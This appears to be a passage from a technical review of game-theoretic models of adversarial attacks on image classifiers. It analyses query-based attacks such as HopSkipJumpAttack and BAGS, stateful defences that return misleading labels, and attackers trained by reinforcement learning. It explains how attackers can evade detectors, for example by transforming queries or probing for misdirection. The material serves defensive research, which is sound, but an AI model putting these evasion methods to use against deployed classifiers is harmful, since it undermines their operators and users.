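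They present the defence as a form of randomised smoothing, in which the defender draws at random from all the equally good values of $v$. But they note that a single fixed $v$ does just as well. The attacker has one attack that is best against every defence, so hiding $v$ would not help.

In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the defence raised accuracy, measured approximately, from 53.3% to 71.2% under the fast gradient method. Under projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step several times, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 94.0%. Accuracy was higher under the repeated attack even though it usually does more damage than a single step, so these figures probably depend heavily on the assumption of a flat boundary.

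Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, use a game to build transfer attacks. The attacker knows what type of network the target is and has similar training data, but can't query it. The attacker trains a generator $g$, which alters pictures, against a stand-in classifier $f$, which learns to label the altered pictures correctly:

$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f\in F}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big].$$

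$F$ is the set of classifiers that might include the target, and $z$ is a random input that lets the generator vary its changes. The real operator makes no move in this game. The attacker plays both sides to prepare for the classifier in $F$ that is hardest to fool.

Bose and colleagues prove that the order of moves makes no difference if the loss is convex, the generator can produce any permitted change, and $F$ is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Averaging closes the gap here, just as mixing closed the gap between 4 and 6 with two radii. The equilibrium generator then guarantees at least a certain average loss against every classifier in $F$. Networks of a fixed design don't form a convex set, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them and serves only as motivation.

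The attack still worked well in practice. With a ResNet-18 as the stand-in, it fooled VGG-16 networks on 93.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 77.4% for the best of four earlier transfer attacks. It was much less effective against an adversarially trained classifier by Mądry and colleagues, whose error rate rose from 12.9% to 21.6%.

### Beliefs instead of common knowledge

Standard game theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows both sides' payoffs, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this unrealistic in security, where attackers hide their aims and resources. Their alternative is adversarial risk analysis, in which the operator assigns probabilities to the payoffs and beliefs that an attacker might have.

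For each possible defence $d$, the operator repeatedly draws an imaginary attacker from this range and works out that attacker's best move. The results give an estimated probability $p(a\mid d)$ for each attack $a$. The operator then chooses

$$d^*=\arg\max_d \sum_a u(d,a)\,p(a\mid d),$$

where $u$ is the operator's own payoff. If both sides move at once, the operator must also estimate what the attacker expects the operator to do, and what the attacker thinks the operator expects in turn. The analysis stops at the level where the operator has no more information to draw on.

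Acting on a belief about the attacker can give the operator a lower expected loss than the equilibrium strategy, but it gives up that strategy's guarantee. In the game with two radii, suppose the operator believes that the attacker is equally likely to send close or spread queries. The narrow radius has an expected loss of 6 and the wide one 3.5, so the operator picks the wide one. If the belief is right, the expected loss is 1.4 points lower than at equilibrium. If the attacker always spreads the queries, the operator loses 6.

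Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate the method with a spam filter. Adding one word typical of legitimate mail to each spam message reduced an ordinary filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%. A filter that accounted for such attacks reached 91.9%. The example doesn't test attack methods that the operator never considered.

### Switching defences over time

In moving-target defence, an operator keeps changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. The operator needs a rule for when to switch, especially if switching takes a lot of resources. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) developed one in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*.

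In the main example, a web application has four configurations, which are the states of the game. At each step, the operator either keeps the current configuration or switches to another, which reduces performance. The attacker chooses from real software exploits listed in a public database. There are three types of attacker, and the operator knows only how likely each type is. The attacker knows the operator's switching probabilities but not which configuration the operator will pick next.

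Sengupta and Kambhampati look for a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the operator commits to switching probabilities and each type of attacker plays a best response. If an attacker has several equally good responses, they assume it picks the one that is best for the operator, whereas Brückner and Scheffer assumed the worst one. The optimistic assumption ensures that a solution exists, but it may understate the operator's losses. Only the operator needs to randomise, since an attacker who knows the probabilities can pick a best response.

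Experts can rarely put numbers on all the payoffs, so the operator learns them in a simulator. For each state $s$, defence $d$ and attack $a$, the learning algorithm keeps an estimate $Q$ of the long-run payoff and updates it after every step:

$$Q(s,d,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,d,a)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The algorithm keeps such estimates for both the attacker and the classifier. After each update, it solves the small leader-follower game defined by these estimates and adopts the solution as the new policy.

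Sengupta and Kambhampati prove that this process converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and in their simulation it improved on the best earlier policy for the web application. But real attacks are too rare to learn from, so the operator also has to simulate the attacker, and the learned policy depends on how realistic that simulation is.

### What an operator gains by hiding its choice

Randomising works only if the operator can keep the current choice secret. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much this secrecy helps the operator against transfer attacks. The operator deploys either an ordinary or a hardened classifier, and the attacker builds adversarial examples on an ordinary or a hardened surrogate.

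In tests of nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, attackers usually did better with a surrogate that matched the target. On CIFAR-10, attacks using ordinary surrogates raised the error rate of hardened targets by at most 4.6 percentage points, compared with up to 17.2 for attacks using hardened surrogates. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which kind of classifier the operator uses.

The table shows the average share of ImageNet pictures that the targets mislabelled under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM.

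| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If both sides choose at the same time, the operator should deploy the ordinary classifier 21.53% of the time, which gives an error rate of 36.07%. An operator who must announce the choice does best with the hardened classifier, at 36.41%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points here. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, it lowered the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases and made no difference in the other 7. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy lowered the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

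These differences are small, and they don't show that operators have to hide their policy, because in the transparent version the operator has to commit to one kind of classifier. An operator who published the 21.53% but kept each draw secret would still have an error rate of 36.07%, just as the operator in the game with two radii could publish the 5/9.

In the VNI-FGSM example, the ordinary classifier is useful only because it misclassifies fewer unaltered pictures, 24.22% compared with 28.34% for the hardened one. With a hardened surrogate, the attack adds 10.62 points to the ordinary classifier's error rate and 8.07 to the hardened one's. If the operator counted only the errors that the attack adds, the hardened classifier would be better against either surrogate, and the operator would gain nothing from secrecy. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing several defences with different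 weaknesses would help more, but they didn't test this.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Most realistic games are too large to solve, so researchers need a way to tell how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. The usual measure is exploitability. Let each player in turn switch to a best response while the other's policy stays fixed, and add up the gains:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\big[v_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})-v_i(\pi)\big].$$

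Here $\pi$ is the set of policies, $v_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, $b_i$ is that player's best response and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy. Exploitability is this sum divided by the number of players. In the game with two radii, suppose the attacker always spreads the queries and the operator always uses the wide radius. The attacker can't improve on its payoff of 6, but the operator could improve its own by 2 by switching to the narrow radius, so the exploitability is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. At equilibrium it is 0. *ApproxED* (2023) describes training methods that reduce an estimate of exploitability directly, because earlier methods for finding equilibria often cycle.

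In a large game, even the best response is too hard to compute exactly. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) approximate it by fixing one player's policy and training the other against it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Timbers and colleagues also show why results against one opponent can mislead. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game, a strong program beat a trained agent by an average of 0.72 points per game. The best responses to that agent gained a total of 4.78 over the two seats, or about 2.4 per game. A random agent was slightly less exploitable, with a total of 4.74. Similarly, a defence's record against one attack, such as Blacklight's against an unmodified HopSkipJumpAttack, doesn't show how it would do against the best attack.

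A learned response may miss part of what an opponent could exploit. Timbers and colleagues' learned response found 4.46 of the 4.78 points available in Leduc poker, but only 69% of the possible gain against a Texas hold'em player who always calls. So a learned attack can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. Their search could also consult the opponent's policy, which a label-only attacker can't do.

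### Where repeated queries fit

None of these models of attacks on classifiers includes an attacker who learns from one query and uses the answer to choose the next.

| Model | Repeated moves | What the attacker knows before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Brückner and Scheffer | No | The whole filter |
| Pal and Vidal | No | The classifier's gradients and the defender's strategy |
| Bose and colleagues | No | The type of classifier, but not the classifier itself |
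| Rios Insua and colleagues | Only in an extension | Varies between versions |
| Sengupta and Kambhampati | Yes | The current configuration and the switching probabilities |
| Fenaux and colleagues | No | At most, whether the classifier is hardened |

In the extension by Rios Insua and colleagues, a player updates its beliefs about an opponent over many rounds. They tested it on the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, and found that the player who modelled the opponent reached its preferred outcome. They didn't apply it to queries against a classifier.

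Researchers also disagree about which one-shot game best describes a query attack. Rios Insua and colleagues treat black-box attacks as simultaneous games, because the attacker begins without information about the classifier. Fenaux and colleagues treat them as leader-follower games, because the attacker can react to what the classifier returns. Each view fits a different stage of the attack. An attacker using HopSkipJumpAttack begins with no knowledge of the boundary, but after several thousand queries can estimate it well near one photograph. Meanwhile, a stateful defence collects information about the attacker.

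Fenaux and colleagues left query attacks out of their experiments partly because operators can limit the number of queries, although such limits barely slow an attack on a single image. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues model the contest as a turn-based game with hidden information to include what each side learns along the way.

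## The Adversarial Markov Game and its theorems

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call their turn-based model the Adversarial Markov Game and draw four conclusions from it. A model that always returns its true decision can't stop a decision-based attack, an active defence hinders any attack that doesn't adjust, an attack can learn to evade the defence, and the defence can then learn to catch the attack again. The proofs are short, and each needs conditions that the theorem statements omit.

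### Players, moves and hidden information

The game has seven elements, written $\langle i,S,O,A,\tau,r,\gamma\rangle$. The last column of the table shows what they are for the cat-and-dog service.

| Element | Symbol | In the cat-and-dog service |
|---|---|---|
| Players | $i\in\{\mathcal D,\mathcal A\}$ | The operator (defender) and the attacker |
| States | $S$ | The stored queries, the attack's progress and the query now waiting for an answer |
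| Observations | $O^{\mathcal D},O^{\mathcal A}$ | The operator sees incoming pictures and its own store. The attacker sees its own pictures and the labels it gets back. |
| Actions | $A^{\mathcal D},A^{\mathcal A}$ | The operator decides whether to answer honestly. The attacker chooses the settings that produce its next queries. |
| Transitions | $\tau(s,a^i,s')$ | The probability that state $s$ becomes $s'$ after player $i$ makes move $a^i$ |
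| Rewards | $r^{\mathcal D},r^{\mathcal A}$ | For example, points for catching attack queries, and points for getting closer to the original |
| Discounts | $\gamma^i$, from 0 up to but not including 1 | How much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one |

A reward that arrives $k$ moves later counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one that arrives now. With $\gamma=0.99$, a player who moved once per query would give almost no weight to a reward 1,000 queries away. An attacker running HopSkipJumpAttack chooses settings only once per round, and 5,000 queries allow about sixteen rounds. A reward at the end therefore still counts about 85% as much as an immediate one.

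The model treats honest customers' queries as moves by nature, game theory's term for chance events that serve nobody's aims, rather than as moves by players. Customers in the model therefore never leave a service that keeps giving them wrong answers. Their interests matter only if the operator's reward includes a penalty for those answers.

### One query, step by step

Suppose the attacker wants the service to label a photograph of a cat as "dog", and HopSkipJumpAttack has already found a picture on the decision boundary. The attacker's policy sets the length and number of the probes based on the progress so far. HopSkipJumpAttack then generates the first probe and submits it.

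The operator receives a picture without knowing whether nature or the attacker sent it. In the defence that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues designed, a neural network converts the picture into a short encoding. The operator's policy then sets a radius around the encoding of the last query the operator judged to be part of an attack. If the new encoding is 0.3 away and the radius is 0.4, the operator flags the query, makes its encoding the new centre, and returns the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier ranks "dog" first and "cat" second, the attacker receives "cat".

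The attacker can't tell from the answer that it is false. HopSkipJumpAttack counts the probe against the direction it tested, although that direction did lead into "dog". The state now includes another flagged query in the operator's store, which the attacker can't see, and an error in the attacker's estimate, which the operator can't see. The operator moves again at the next query, but the attacker's policy acts again only at the end of the round, which may be hundreds of queries away.

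### Why a fixed opponent leaves an ordinary decision problem

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues took this structure from the turn-taking partially observable Markov games of Greenwald, Li and Sodomka. Those games generalise extensive-form games, which are trees of moves used to model contests with hidden information, such as poker. If every player but one follows a fixed policy, the remaining player faces a single-agent decision problem, and the best policy for it is a best response in the original game.

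To see why, fix the operator's policy $\pi^{\mathcal D}$. The attacker makes move $a$ in state $s$, which leads to some state $s'$. The operator sees its part of that state, $o^{\mathcal D}(s')$, and replies with move $b$, which leads to $s''$. Averaging over everything the attacker doesn't control gives

$$P(s''\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'}\tau(s,a,s')\sum_{b}\pi^{\mathcal D}\big(b\mid o^{\mathcal D}(s')\big)\,\tau(s',b,s'').$$

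The operator's move no longer appears on the left side of the equation because it has been averaged into the environment's transition function, along with nature's benign queries. To the attacker, the operator is now part of the environment.

The attacker still can't see the full state, so it has to work with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose it thinks the service is equally likely to use a narrow or a wide detection radius. A pair of queries collides 90% of the time under the wide radius and 10% under the narrow one. If the service rejects the second query, the attacker's probability for the wide radius rises from 50% to 90%. The belief changes by a fixed rule after each answer, so it can serve as the state of a new, fully observed Markov decision process.

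This reduction makes the problem well defined, but it can still be hard to solve. When the other players' policies are fixed, a player who sees the whole state can compute a best response in polynomial time. If players have private information, the problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Best Response Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Stochastic Games* (2021), and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems that hard. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to find good policies by trial and error, and replace the exact belief with a few summary numbers or a learned encoding.

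The reduction also requires the other players to stay fixed, and it fails when all of them are learning at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts such correspondences by strength and places this one in the weakest group. In principle, the state could also include the operator's learning algorithm and current weights. But the attacker would then have to anticipate how each of its queries changes the operator's training, and it couldn't restart a live service's training to try again.

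### False answers and memory

In their first proposition, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues state that an operator needs both memory and a rule other than returning the top label to keep HopSkipJumpAttack at an average distance of at least $\varepsilon$ from the original picture, even after adversarial training. Memory allows the same picture to get different answers in different contexts.

The proof relies on HopSkipJumpAttack using only the classifier's labels. Under the convergence theorem of Chen and colleagues, the attack approaches a stationary point if all the labels are honest. The proof assumes that the distance at that point is below $\varepsilon$. This would violate the requirement, so some labels must be false or missing. The operator has frozen the network and can therefore change only the rule that turns the network's outputs into an answer.

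The gap is that reaching a stationary point does not guarantee a distance below $\varepsilon$. At a stationary point, the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, which can happen at any distance. If the boundary near a cat photograph is flat and its nearest point is at distance 4, HopSkipJumpAttack will converge to a picture at distance 4. This exceeds the threshold of 3 that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use, even though the model returned its actual prediction for every query.

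Certified classifiers give a more general counterexample. A classifier is certified robust at radius $\varepsilon$ around a picture if there is a proof that no change smaller than $\varepsilon$ alters the label. No attack can succeed there with a change smaller than $\varepsilon$, however much it learns, so the operator can keep returning the top label with no memory. Ordinary adversarial training does not provide such a proof, but the proposition does not exclude a hardened classifier that has one.

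The formula in the proposition sums the distances over $N$ attacks instead of averaging them. With enough attacks, the sum exceeds any threshold even for an undefended classifier, so the claim makes sense only for the average. The proof also relies on the convergence theorem, which has a gap because it assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient.

A narrower claim still holds when an honest classifier has an adversarial example within the threshold and the attack would find it. In that case, the operator can prevent the attack from succeeding only by changing some answers. Many pictures probably meet that condition, since even the best hardened classifiers misclassify some pictures after changes smaller than a threshold of 3 allows.

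The proof that a perfect defence needs memory starts from two identical images, one from an attack in progress and one from an honest customer. A perfect defence would mislead the attacker and answer the customer correctly, but a defence based only on the image has to treat both alike. The argument is correct, but operators would accept an imperfect defence. A defence without memory could refuse every image close to the decision boundary, where nearly all attack probes lie but few honest customers' images do.

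A better argument for memory, which the paper doesn't make, is that any fixed rule without memory is just another classifier. If the service refuses pictures near the boundary, the attacker can count a refusal as "not dog" and use HopSkipJumpAttack to map the surface between "dog" answers and refusals, as with any other boundary. The refusals leave the final picture somewhat further from the original, which is the same kind of benefit that hardening provides.

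*On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, a 2024 workshop version of the work by Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, made the claim about all decision-based attacks. The longer paper states it for HopSkipJumpAttack and extends it to the others by intuition. The proof can't support that extension because it relies on a convergence theorem for one attack.

### What false labels cost a fixed attack

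The second proposition is that an attack with fixed settings ends further from the original, on average, when an active defence is running. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove it separately for HopSkipJumpAttack and BAGS.

The proof for HopSkipJumpAttack takes the limit as the share of flagged probes approaches 100%. Every probe then comes back as "cat", and the estimated direction is an average of random directions, which shrinks towards zero as the number of probes grows. The paper concludes that the picture stops moving too early. But HopSkipJumpAttack scales its estimate to length 1 before each step, so a useless estimate would send the picture a full step in a random direction. Either outcome hurts the attack, but the proof covers only the case in which the defence catches every probe.

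The calculation below, which is not in the paper, covers the cases in between. It uses the flat boundary from the earlier analysis of HopSkipJumpAttack, with the picture lying exactly on it. Suppose the defence flags each probe with probability $h$, at random, and answers every flagged probe with "cat". Write $\phi_b$ for the true label of probe $u_b$ and $y_b$ for the returned one, with $+1$ for "dog" and $-1$ for "cat". Then

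$$\mathbb{E}[y_b\mid u_b]=(1-h)\,\phi_b-h .$$

The constant $-h$ multiplies a random direction, which averages out to zero, so the useful part of the estimate shrinks to $1-h$ times its former length. The noise doesn't shrink, because every returned label is still $+1$ or $-1$. Since noise falls only with the square root of the number of probes, the attacker needs $1/(1-h)^2$ times as many probes for the same accuracy, or 100 times as many at $h=0.9$.

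This factor applies to the plain estimator that appears in the proof. HopSkipJumpAttack itself subtracts the average label first, which helps a great deal here. The average is now about $-h$, so each of the many "cat" answers gets a small weight and each of the rare "dog" answers a large one. Subtraction lowers the variance of the labels from 1 to $1-h^2$, and the factor becomes

$$\frac{1-h^2}{(1-h)^2}=\frac{1+h}{1-h},$$

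or 19 at $h=0.9$. If the attacker spent all 5,000 queries of its budget on probes, it would learn as much about the direction as from about 260 honest answers.

The same method shows how other responses affect the number of probes the attacker needs. The table gives the factor by which this number increases when the defence flags 50%, 90% or 99% of probes.

| Answer to a flagged probe | Factor | $h=0.5$ | $h=0.9$ | $h=0.99$ |
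|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible rejection, which the attacker discards | $1/(1-h)$ | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| "Cat", average label subtracted | $(1+h)/(1-h)$ | 3 | 19 | 199 |
| "Cat", plain estimator | $1/(1-h)^2$ | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The opposite of the true label | $1/(1-2h)^2$ | No signal | 1.6 | 1.04 |

A false "cat" label hinders the attacker more than a visible rejection, which supports Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' choice of misdirection. As the last row shows, misdirection can fail if the service reverses most of the labels. The estimate then reliably points the wrong way, and an attacker who notices can reverse it.

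This could happen to the defence in the paper. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe its false answer both as a non-adversarial label and as the second most likely label. The two descriptions usually agree for a probe just inside "dog", but for a probe just inside "cat" the second most likely label is usually "dog", which is adversarial. An operator who followed the second description and flagged nearly every probe would give the attacker almost the whole signal with its sign reversed.

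The calculation covers only the estimate of direction. False answers do more damage to the binary search, where a single false "cat" discards the half that contains the boundary. If flags were random, the attacker could send each picture several times and trust any "dog" it received. At $h=0.9$, 44 "cat" answers in a row would leave less than a 1% chance that the true label was "dog", if both labels were equally likely beforehand. But a stateful defence flags queries for their similarity, so it would detect the repeats.

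For BAGS, the proof looks at the step towards the original, whose length is

$$\big(1.3-\min(\lambda,1)\big)\,c,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of recent queries that were adversarial and $c$ is a constant. A shorter step would leave the next candidate further from the original, but the step gets shorter only if $\lambda$ rises. To the attacker, a false "cat" looks like a failure, so the defence lowers $\lambda$. The step then gets longer and puts the next candidate closer to the original, which is the opposite of what the proposition needs.

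False answers slow BAGS because it keeps a candidate only if the service returns "dog". If the defence hides a share $h$ of these successes at random, BAGS keeps only a share $1-h$ of the moves it would otherwise have kept. With the same step lengths, it needs about $1/(1-h)$ times as many queries to make the same number of moves, or ten times as many at $h=0.9$. Longer steps would waste more queries because they cross back into "cat" more often.

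How much a fixed attack loses therefore depends on the attack and on how much the defence catches. If the defence flags none of the attack's queries, the attack loses nothing, so the proposition requires at least some detection. The workshop version claims that a fixed attack will do "arbitrarily worse", which would require $h$ to get close to 1.

### Learning to evade by trial

An attacker whose settings fail can try others. The third proposition, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call the adversarial policy gradient, says that this search can follow a gradient even though the attacker sees neither the classifier nor the defence. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the attacker's policy $\pi_\theta$. An episode $e$ is one complete attack, and $z_t$ is 1 if the defence flags query $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the number of queries that get through:

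$$r(e)=\sum_t(1-z_t).$$

The proof applies the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(e)]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(e)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(e)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains only the rewards and the attacker's own probabilities, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample of episodes without a formula for the defence.

In a small example, an attacker sends ten queries per episode. It sends them close together with probability $p$ and spreads them out otherwise. The defence lets 1 of the 10 through if they are close and 8 if they are spread. The attacker's reward is the number let through, so its expected reward is $p+8(1-p)$, which has slope $-7$ in $p$. The attacker doesn't know this formula, but it can estimate the slope by multiplying each episode's reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the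 choice it made. That derivative is $1/p$ for a close episode and $-1/(1-p)$ for a spread one, or 2 and $-2$ at $p=0.5$. Close episodes then contribute $1\times2=2$ each and spread ones $8\times(-2)=-16$. Each kind occurs half the time, so the average is $-7$, which matches the slope, and the attacker lowers $p$.

The theorem is sound, but it gives an attacker less than the proposition states, because the reward covers only evasion. A policy that submits unrelated images would get nearly every query through without ever altering the cat image. Spreading queries very far apart has nearly the same result, since the defence can't link them and their labels give the attack no useful information. The workshop version instead gives a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. This matches the attacker's goal, but if no early attempt succeeds, every reward is zero and so is the estimated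 gradient.

Convergence is also weaker than the proof suggests. Gradient ascent may stop at a local optimum, where small adjustments no longer help even though a very different setting would do better. For example, an attack might settle on rotating its pictures slightly when a large change in brightness would have evaded the defence completely. In the proof, the final policy is taken to be the best one for evasion because the reward is highest when the defence flags nothing. But there may be no available setting that avoids every flag, and even if there is one, the search may not find it.

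The attacker also has to know $z_t$, which misdirection hides. Rejecting a query reveals the reward directly, while misdirection returns an ordinary-looking label. According to the workshop version, attackers should still be able to find ways to tell when the defence has acted. For instance, an attacker could resubmit its starting picture, which it knows the service labels "dog", and see whether the answer changes. These checks use up queries, and they are the kind of near-duplicates that a stateful defence is designed to detect.

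Learning also takes many queries. An attacker who trained on 1,000 episodes of 5,000 queries each would submit five million. At the prices Feng and colleagues found, that would cost between 5,000 and 7,500 dollars, though the attacker could then use the trained policy on many pictures.

### A best response for the operator

The corollary applies the argument to the operator instead of the attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum and give the operator a reward of $\sum_t z_t$, one point for each attack query it flags. They then fix the attacker at its best evasive policy $\theta^*$ and have the operator perform gradient ascent on its expected reward. They conclude that, under smoothness assumptions, the operator reaches its best response.

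Taken literally, this reward is maximized by flagging every query, which would catch every attack query but serve no customers. This happens because the zero-sum assumption leaves out the harm of wrong answers to honest queries, which a useful version has to include. The operator's search can also stop at a local optimum, as the attacker's can.

Even a perfect search would give the operator only a best response. Write $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the operator's expected reward when the attacker's policy has parameters $\theta$ and the operator's has parameters $\phi$. The corollary's defence solves the problem on the left, while an operator who expects the attacker to adjust again wants a solution to the one on the right:

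$$\max_{\phi}\,J(\theta^*,\phi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\,J(\theta,\phi).$$

In the game with two detection radii, the defender's best response to spread queries is the narrow radius, but the defender then concedes 8 once the attacker switches to close queries. By mixing the two radii at equilibrium, the defender concedes about 4.9 against either type of query.

In opponent modelling, treating the opponent as fixed is zeroth-level reasoning, in which a player models what the opponent does but not how the opponent will react. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues leave higher levels out of the paper. They consider the operator's best response the optimal defence once the operator has identified the attackers and what they can do, so the result depends on how complete and accurate that identification is.

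If both sides keep learning, their strategies may never settle. Garrido-Merchán's list of correspondences that fail includes theorems showing that there can be no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when each player adjusts without considering the other's payoffs.

### Limits on learning against an opponent who adapts

An operator who keeps adjusting its defence needs a way to judge whether it is learning. The usual measure, external regret, compares its results with those of the best fixed policy against the same sequence of attacks. This can mislead when attackers respond to the defence. Suppose the operator in the game with two radii always uses the wide one, and the attacker responds by spreading out its queries, gaining 6 per round. Against those queries, the narrow radius would have limited the attacker's gain to 4, so the external regret is 2 per round. But if the operator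 had used the narrow radius from the start, the attacker would have kept its queries close together and the operator would have lost 8 per round.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, use policy regret, which includes the opponent's response. If the learner plays policy $\pi^t$ in episode $t$ and the opponent responds by rule $f_t$ to everything played so far, policy regret after $T$ episodes is

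$$\text{PR}(T)=\sup_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi,\,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)}-V^{\pi^t,\,f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)}\Big].$$

$V$ is the learner's expected reward in one episode. The first term is the reward the learner would have received if it had used a given policy throughout and the opponent had responded to that policy. In the example, policy regret is zero if the operator can choose only between fixed radii, because the wide one is the better of the two. If the operator can also redraw the radius at random before each move, policy regret is about 1.1 per round, the gap between 6 and 4.9.

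Learning succeeds if policy regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per episode goes to zero. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that if the opponent can remember everything, then for any learning method there is a game and an opponent for which the regret grows in proportion to $T$. In their proof, the opponent remembers the learner's policy from the first episode, so the learner can't make up for a bad start.

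With a memory-limited opponent, the number of episodes the learner needs can still grow exponentially with episode length if the opponent's responses can change arbitrarily between episodes. This can happen even if the opponent ignores the learner altogether. For a learner with 2 actions and episodes of 20 steps, the formula for the number of episodes contains a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

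Fixing the opponent's response rule doesn't solve the problem either. The learner may be unable to use the opponent's response to one policy to predict its response to an almost identical one, so the learner may have to try every policy. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about a million billion.

Learning becomes feasible if the opponent is also consistent, meaning that it responds in the same way to any two of the learner's policies that agree in a given state at a given step. The learner can then use what it sees in one episode to help predict others. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give algorithms for this setting whose regret grows with $\sqrt T$. If the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner should change its policy rarely, because the opponent keeps reacting to the old policy for a while after each change.

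They argue that a self-interested opponent would naturally behave consistently, but an attacker who plans ahead might not. Suppose two defences treat the first batch of probes identically, but only one flags the binary search that follows. The attacker's best first batch may differ between the two defences, because it depends on what comes next. Such a difference would break the consistency condition even though the attacker is acting in its own interest.

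These results describe the worst case, so they don't show that every learning defence will fail against every attacker. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, an operator can still learn to do about as well as at equilibrium, because known algorithms can approach the equilibrium value with regret of order $\sqrt T$, whatever the opponent does. But the operator may be unable to learn the policy that would have drawn the mildest response from a particular attacker.

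The same limits apply to an attacker learning against an operator that adapts. They disappear if the opponent keeps one fixed policy regardless of what the learner does, which is the case Tsingenopoulos and colleagues analyse.

The 2024 results assume that the learner sees the full state and the opponent's moves, which neither side does in a query attack. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains regret of order $\sqrt T$ with hidden information under three conditions. The opponent's memory must be limited or fade quickly, a short run of observations must reveal enough about the hidden state, and small changes in the learner's policy must cause only small changes in the opponent's responses.

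The attacker in the game with two radii violates the last condition because its best response jumps at the operator's equilibrium mix, which uses the narrow radius 5/9 of the time. If the operator uses the narrow radius slightly more often than that, the attacker does best by sending only close queries. If the operator uses it slightly less often, the attacker does best by sending only spread ones. An attacker who shifted gradually towards whichever kind of query was doing better would satisfy the condition.

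## Attack and defence agents trained against each other on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested their game with two reinforcement learning agents. The attack agent learned the settings of BAGS or HopSkipJumpAttack, and the defence agent learned how readily to treat a query as part of an attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without a defence, BAGS succeeded 5% of the time with its default settings and 100% after tuning. A fixed defence stopped default BAGS completely, but retuning raised its success rate to 93%. Against a learned defence, retrained BAGS succeeded only 30% of the time and retrained HopSkipJumpAttack only 2%.

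HopSkipJumpAttack modified by OARS succeeded 50% of the time against a later version of the learned defence, even though those last figures make the defence look strong.

### One test episode

Each episode is a targeted attack on one picture. The simulator picks an original and a starting picture at random from those the classifier labels correctly. The average L2 distance between the two is 20.01 on CIFAR-10 and 10.62 on MNIST. The attacker has up to 5,000 queries to bring the altered picture within a distance of 3 of the original.

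After each answer, the simulator picks the next query, which has a 50% chance of coming from the attacker and is otherwise a benign picture. Like Blacklight, the defence ignores accounts and uses only the picture. The team also added random noise to the benign pictures, because otherwise the defence could have recognised attacks by their noise alone.

Every scenario uses the same 100 episodes, so a measured success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a measured rate of 50% with a true rate between about 40% and 60%.

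### What the attack agent sees and controls

The BAGS agent controls the size of the sideways step, the size of the step towards the original, and the weights given to the mask and to the smooth noise patterns. The HopSkipJumpAttack agent controls the length and number of the probes and the size of the jump along the estimated direction.

Before each choice, the agent receives eight numbers, including the number of queries used so far, the share of queries that got the wrong label, the starting and current distances from the original, and how fast the distance has been falling. The agent is never told whether the service has flagged a query or whether a defence is running.

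When the defence became too strong for these settings alone, the team also let the agent rotate, flip, crop, shift, sharpen or brighten each query, and control how strongly and how often it did so. As with query blinding, stronger transformations hide the queries better but make the labels less reliable.

The team tried several rewards for the attacker, most of them based on reducing the distance. One of those for HopSkipJumpAttack pays only when the budget runs out:

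$$\frac{2\,(g-d)}{g},$$

where $g$ is the starting distance and $d$ the final one. An attack that gets from 20 to 5 earns 1.5. Another pays for each reduction as it happens, in proportion to the current distance, so that progress close to the original counts for more.

### What the defence agent sees and controls

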